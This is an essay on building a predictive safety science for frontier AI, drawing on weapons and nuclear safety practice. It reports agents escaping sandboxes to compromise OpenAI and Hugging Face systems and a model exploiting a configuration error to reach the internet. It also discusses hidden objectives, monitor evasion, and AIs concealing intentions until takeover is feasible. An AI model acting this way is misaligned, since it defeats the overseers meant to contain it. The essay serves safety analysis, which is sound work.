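Warhead designers list the ways a weapon could fail and estimate how far it is from each. The closest equivalent in AI is a set of capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026. According to its *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

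These thresholds describe what a model can do. In the critical AI regime, developers also need to know whether the model would use those capabilities against their intentions, and they have no comparable scale for that. A fuller watch list might include the share of sabotage attempts that a monitor misses, or how far a model follows its grader instead of its developer. Each entry would need the value at which the safety argument fails. Nobody knows, for example, whether the 78-point gap that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 is close to that value.

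### A theory that connects the laboratory to real stakes

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that AI researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them.

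He gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of values that only partly carried over. The agents kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them but took other actions that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings. A useful theory would have predicted which rules the agents would keep.

Such a theory wouldn't have to explain everything about a model. Much of the prediction of global warming rests on the conservation of energy. AI researchers might be able to predict a lot if they established one comparable fact, such as that a model's honesty doesn't depend on its estimate of the chance of getting away with a lie. Trait Selection Decomposition is a start, but it covers only how traits spread during training.

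### Experiments that approach the regime safely

The AI counterpart of the weapons scientist's subcritical experiment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to escape from its sandboxes. The company trains its research models without live internet access and automatically pauses work if one reaches the internet. It does not claim that the sandboxes are impossible to breach.

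The Hugging Face attack began as an experiment of this kind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A model may be better at finding flaws in a sandbox's software than the people who wrote it.

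Experimenters could also give models real but reversible powers and raise the stakes in steps. If willingness to misbehave rises gradually with opportunity, they could measure the trend and extrapolate it. But suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks it has a better than even chance of success. Experiments that offer it chances of 1%, 5% and 20% would all show perfect behaviour, and extrapolating from them would wrongly predict perfect behaviour at 90%.

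### Forecasts registered before each model

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss and UK AISI's forecast that oversight would weaken are early examples of predictions that someone later checked. In a proper register, the developer would give an outside body its probability ranges for the quantities on the watch list before a training run ends, and that body would score them, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub scored epidemiologists' forecasts. The list should include behaviour, such as how often monitors will raise a serious alarm in the model's first month of internal use.

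A good forecasting record would take a long time to build. Suppose a team's 90% ranges contain the outcome ten times in a row. This shows at 95% confidence only that their true coverage exceeds 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%, by the same calculation as for a clean test record. The team would need 29 straight hits to show that it exceeds 90%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With one miss, they would need 46 forecasts in total.

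Requiring 29 straight hits would be a strange way to license forecasters, however. A team whose ranges have 90% coverage has only a 5% chance of managing it, and a team that did would probably have made its ranges too wide. Short records are better for catching bad forecasters than for certifying good ones. If a team's "90%" ranges actually contain the outcome 60% of the time, it has an 83% chance of missing at least three of ten forecasts, compared with 7% for a well-calibrated team.

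All these figures assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about one model tend to succeed or fail together because they depend on the same training run. If ten forecasts for each of three model generations were all hits, treating them as independent would put true coverage above 90%. If results within a generation instead have a correlation of 0.5, each generation counts as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent forecasts, by a standard formula from survey sampling. The 30 hits then count as roughly 5.5, and the lower bound on coverage drops to about 58%.

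Making more forecasts about each model hardly helps. With that correlation, any number of forecasts per generation is worth at most two independent ones, so getting the equivalent of 29 would take at least 15 generations, or more than seven years at two generations a year.

The record would also come entirely from models that were too weak, or too well contained, to cause a catastrophe. It could still show how quickly forecast errors grow as forecasts extend further beyond the data, which would give developers some idea of how large a step they can safely take.

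### Margins that widen with uncertainty

A developer could borrow the ratio of margin to uncertainty, M/U, from the weapons laboratories and require more distance from a threshold when its forecasts are poor. Suppose monitors of written reasoning become unreliable once a model can solve 80-minute problems without writing anything down. The current model can solve 20-minute problems this way, so the threshold is two doublings away. If the developer expects the next model to add one doubling, the remaining margin, M, is one doubling. If such forecasts usually miss by half a doubling, U is half a doubling and M/U is 2.

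Now suppose the developer wants to use a new training method and doubles its uncertainty to allow for surprises. The ratio falls to 1. The developer could respond by taking a smaller step. If the next model adds only half a doubling, M rises to 1.5. If the uncertainty also shrinks in proportion to the step, U falls back to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 3.

OpenAI says it has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is the right kind of decision, but its framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, which is vague. GAO criticised the founding paper on warhead margins for a similar problem.

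### Independent assessors with full access

In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside organisations assess its models from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as the first participants, and sets out protocols for secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. In September OpenAI had backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

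Assessors' findings can depend on their access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model queries, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that testing from outside, which is all most researchers can do, may miss a great deal.

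The larger gap is in authority. The Finnish regulator could refuse Posiva a licence, while OpenAI's assessors take part in a voluntary pilot. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its recommendations.

### A rule for stopping

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system the company has built to halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened safeguards. From 20 September to 1 October, the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one exploited a configuration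 error to gain limited internet access.

Both pauses followed incidents. A stopping rule would set the condition for a pause before a company has spent heavily on a model and has reasons to interpret the evidence favourably. At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or how a developer would pass it.

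Registered forecasts could provide the trigger for stopping work, though a simple rule would stop it too often. If a developer files 20 independent 95% ranges and stops at the first miss, it has a 64% chance of stopping even if its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. It would do better to stop when a quantity with a small safety margin falls outside its range in the dangerous direction. The rule should also cover restarting, because a fix that works only on the incident that revealed the problem is weak evidence that the cause has gone.

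### Whether such a science is possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that laboratory work produces evidence. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they object to extending that evidence to an AI that could really take over, arguing that doing so depends on an "untested theory of cognition". If AI systems design their own successors, researchers must also rely on an untested theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

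Predicting AI behaviour in the critical regime has been compared to relying on Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests and still fails near the speed of light. The available warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. If aliens had promised Earth riches for making an interstellar delivery and threatened to destroy it if the delivery failed, a regulator would have had to refuse because of Mercury's orbit, even though nearly all the other evidence supported the theory.

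The example also shows that a good theory can apply to very different cases, since Newton's laws work for falling apples and for most planetary motion. The dispute therefore depends on whether a real chance to take over adds something new, as very high speed does in physics. Yudkowsky and Soares identify a plausible difference, which is that an AI that wanted power would have good reason to act on that desire only when it had such a chance.

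*Will there be warning shots?* argues that early failures probably won't teach AI developers enough. It contrasts AI companies with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line and found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it.

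A common reply is that AI systems won't go from no power to total power in one jump. In the mock-dictator example, the co-worker would first be the real mayor of a town, then run a province, and only later a country, so each job would test him with more real power. Successive AI systems with bad intentions could pass every such test only if they hid those intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If a system had 1,000 chances to reveal a bad intention, and an independent 1% probability of doing so each time, the probability that it never did would be about 0.004%. A new environment is not always a problem either, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

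OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which small steps helped. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged the remaining misses to be minor. The replay was not an out-of-sample test, because the developers already knew about those failures. Several weeks of renewed use without a serious breach were better evidence, though only for similar uses.

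The small-steps argument has two weaknesses. First, an AI that sees no chance of success has nothing to hide yet, so some of 1,000 uneventful trials may not have tested whether it would give itself away. Second, when developers train away each failure they see, the remaining failures are increasingly ones their monitors can't detect.

Faster progress also leaves less time for checking. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Developers could keep each step the same size by releasing models twice as often, but they would have half as long to study each one. Even with small steps, one of them leads to the first system that could succeed. Developers would need to know how much that system differs from the previous one in the ways that matter, but they have no accepted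 way to measure this, just as warhead designers had no accepted way to measure how much two designs differed.

Others hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, can make such predictions possible. If researchers could see why a model behaves well, they could check whether the reason would still apply when it had real power. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal of having such methods reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The audit by Marks and colleagues gave this approach some support, because interpretability tools helped expose the hidden objective.

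Anthropic has since narrowed its aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. For now, interpretability gives developers another useful but imperfect measurement, not a theory of what a model would do with real power.

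Yudkowsky and Soares are right that laboratory tests alone can't remove the last extrapolation to untested conditions. That is also true of warheads and waste repositories, so it doesn't make a predictive science impossible. Their stronger point is that AI researchers lack the well-tested laws that sometimes make long extrapolations work, and Pachocki largely agrees. He concludes that safety standards should be mandatory and that developers should slow down when confidence is low, while Yudkowsky and Soares want frontier development to stop.

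### Safety cases and risk assessments for AI

In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues proposed that AI developers adopt the safety case, which the nuclear industry and other safety-critical industries already used. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

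OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides safeguards into three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and each review is a natural point for developers to require a safety case. Developers also get real evidence at each stage, since they examine alerts from internal use before releasing a model.

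The hardest part of a safety case for the critical regime is the argument about what a powerful model would choose to do. The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe fails by definition in this regime, and the argument that monitors and sandboxes would stop it is weakening as models get better at evading both. If that argument fails too, a developer can argue only that the model wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe, which requires the missing theory. A safety case can usefully show that this theory is missing, but organising the evidence well doesn't supply it.

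Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely the different paths to an accident are. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt it from nuclear power and aerospace in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities and other characteristics, trace how each could lead to harm, and assign bands of likelihood and severity, recording their assumptions as they go. This should make them less likely to overlook a path to harm, which Weinberg saw as a problem in reactor studies.

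The probabilities are much harder to defend than the list. Reactor analysts can test pumps and valves thousands of times, but no AI developer has comparable failure rates for a model's motives. Suppose a path to catastrophe has four steps, and assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1% and 10%. The product is then between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. Multiplying also assumes either that the steps are independent or that each estimate takes the earlier steps into account. A model deliberately working towards an outcome would look for a way past every safeguard, so having passed the first three makes it more likely to pass the fourth.

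### Limits based on perplexity

A simpler proposal would limit how capable models become until safety research catches up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested comparing developers' progress by their models' perplexity, which is e^L for a model with loss L. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

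Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. On its log-perplexity scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 measured about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*). Pachocki associates that lower range with the emergence of transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, but he made the connection after those abilities had appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. The scale can therefore indicate that a model is stronger than the last one without showing how close it is to a dangerous threshold.

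A limit on perplexity would also not restrict what developers add after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining strength hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap just below GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress in that period. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models whose parameters anyone can download, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a cap could cut the pace of progress by about half at most.

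Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit: it misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number through how they train and measure, and a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

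Some figures in his reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), illustrate the first drawback. The capability score is Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not their levels.

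*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be very capable, but it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives words containing that letter a probability of zero. A subtler trick might be enough. If a developer made a model assign one-thousandth of the proper probability to 1% of words, its loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. If OpenAI's scale uses the same units, that is nearly the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Auditors would have to inspect the training methods and data to detect such changes.

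Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once the limit rose. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, because it would buy time and others could improve it. That seems fair, since a rough limit can be useful before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins, as a conservative dike height was for Dutch engineers. But developers should expect a perplexity limit to slow progress, and they shouldn't assume that a model that complies with it is safe.

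Kaplan would track several quantities together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is probably the most useful for a stopping rule, because it affects whether developers could detect a problem in time. Before measuring the next model, they would still have to decide how much of this ability is too much.
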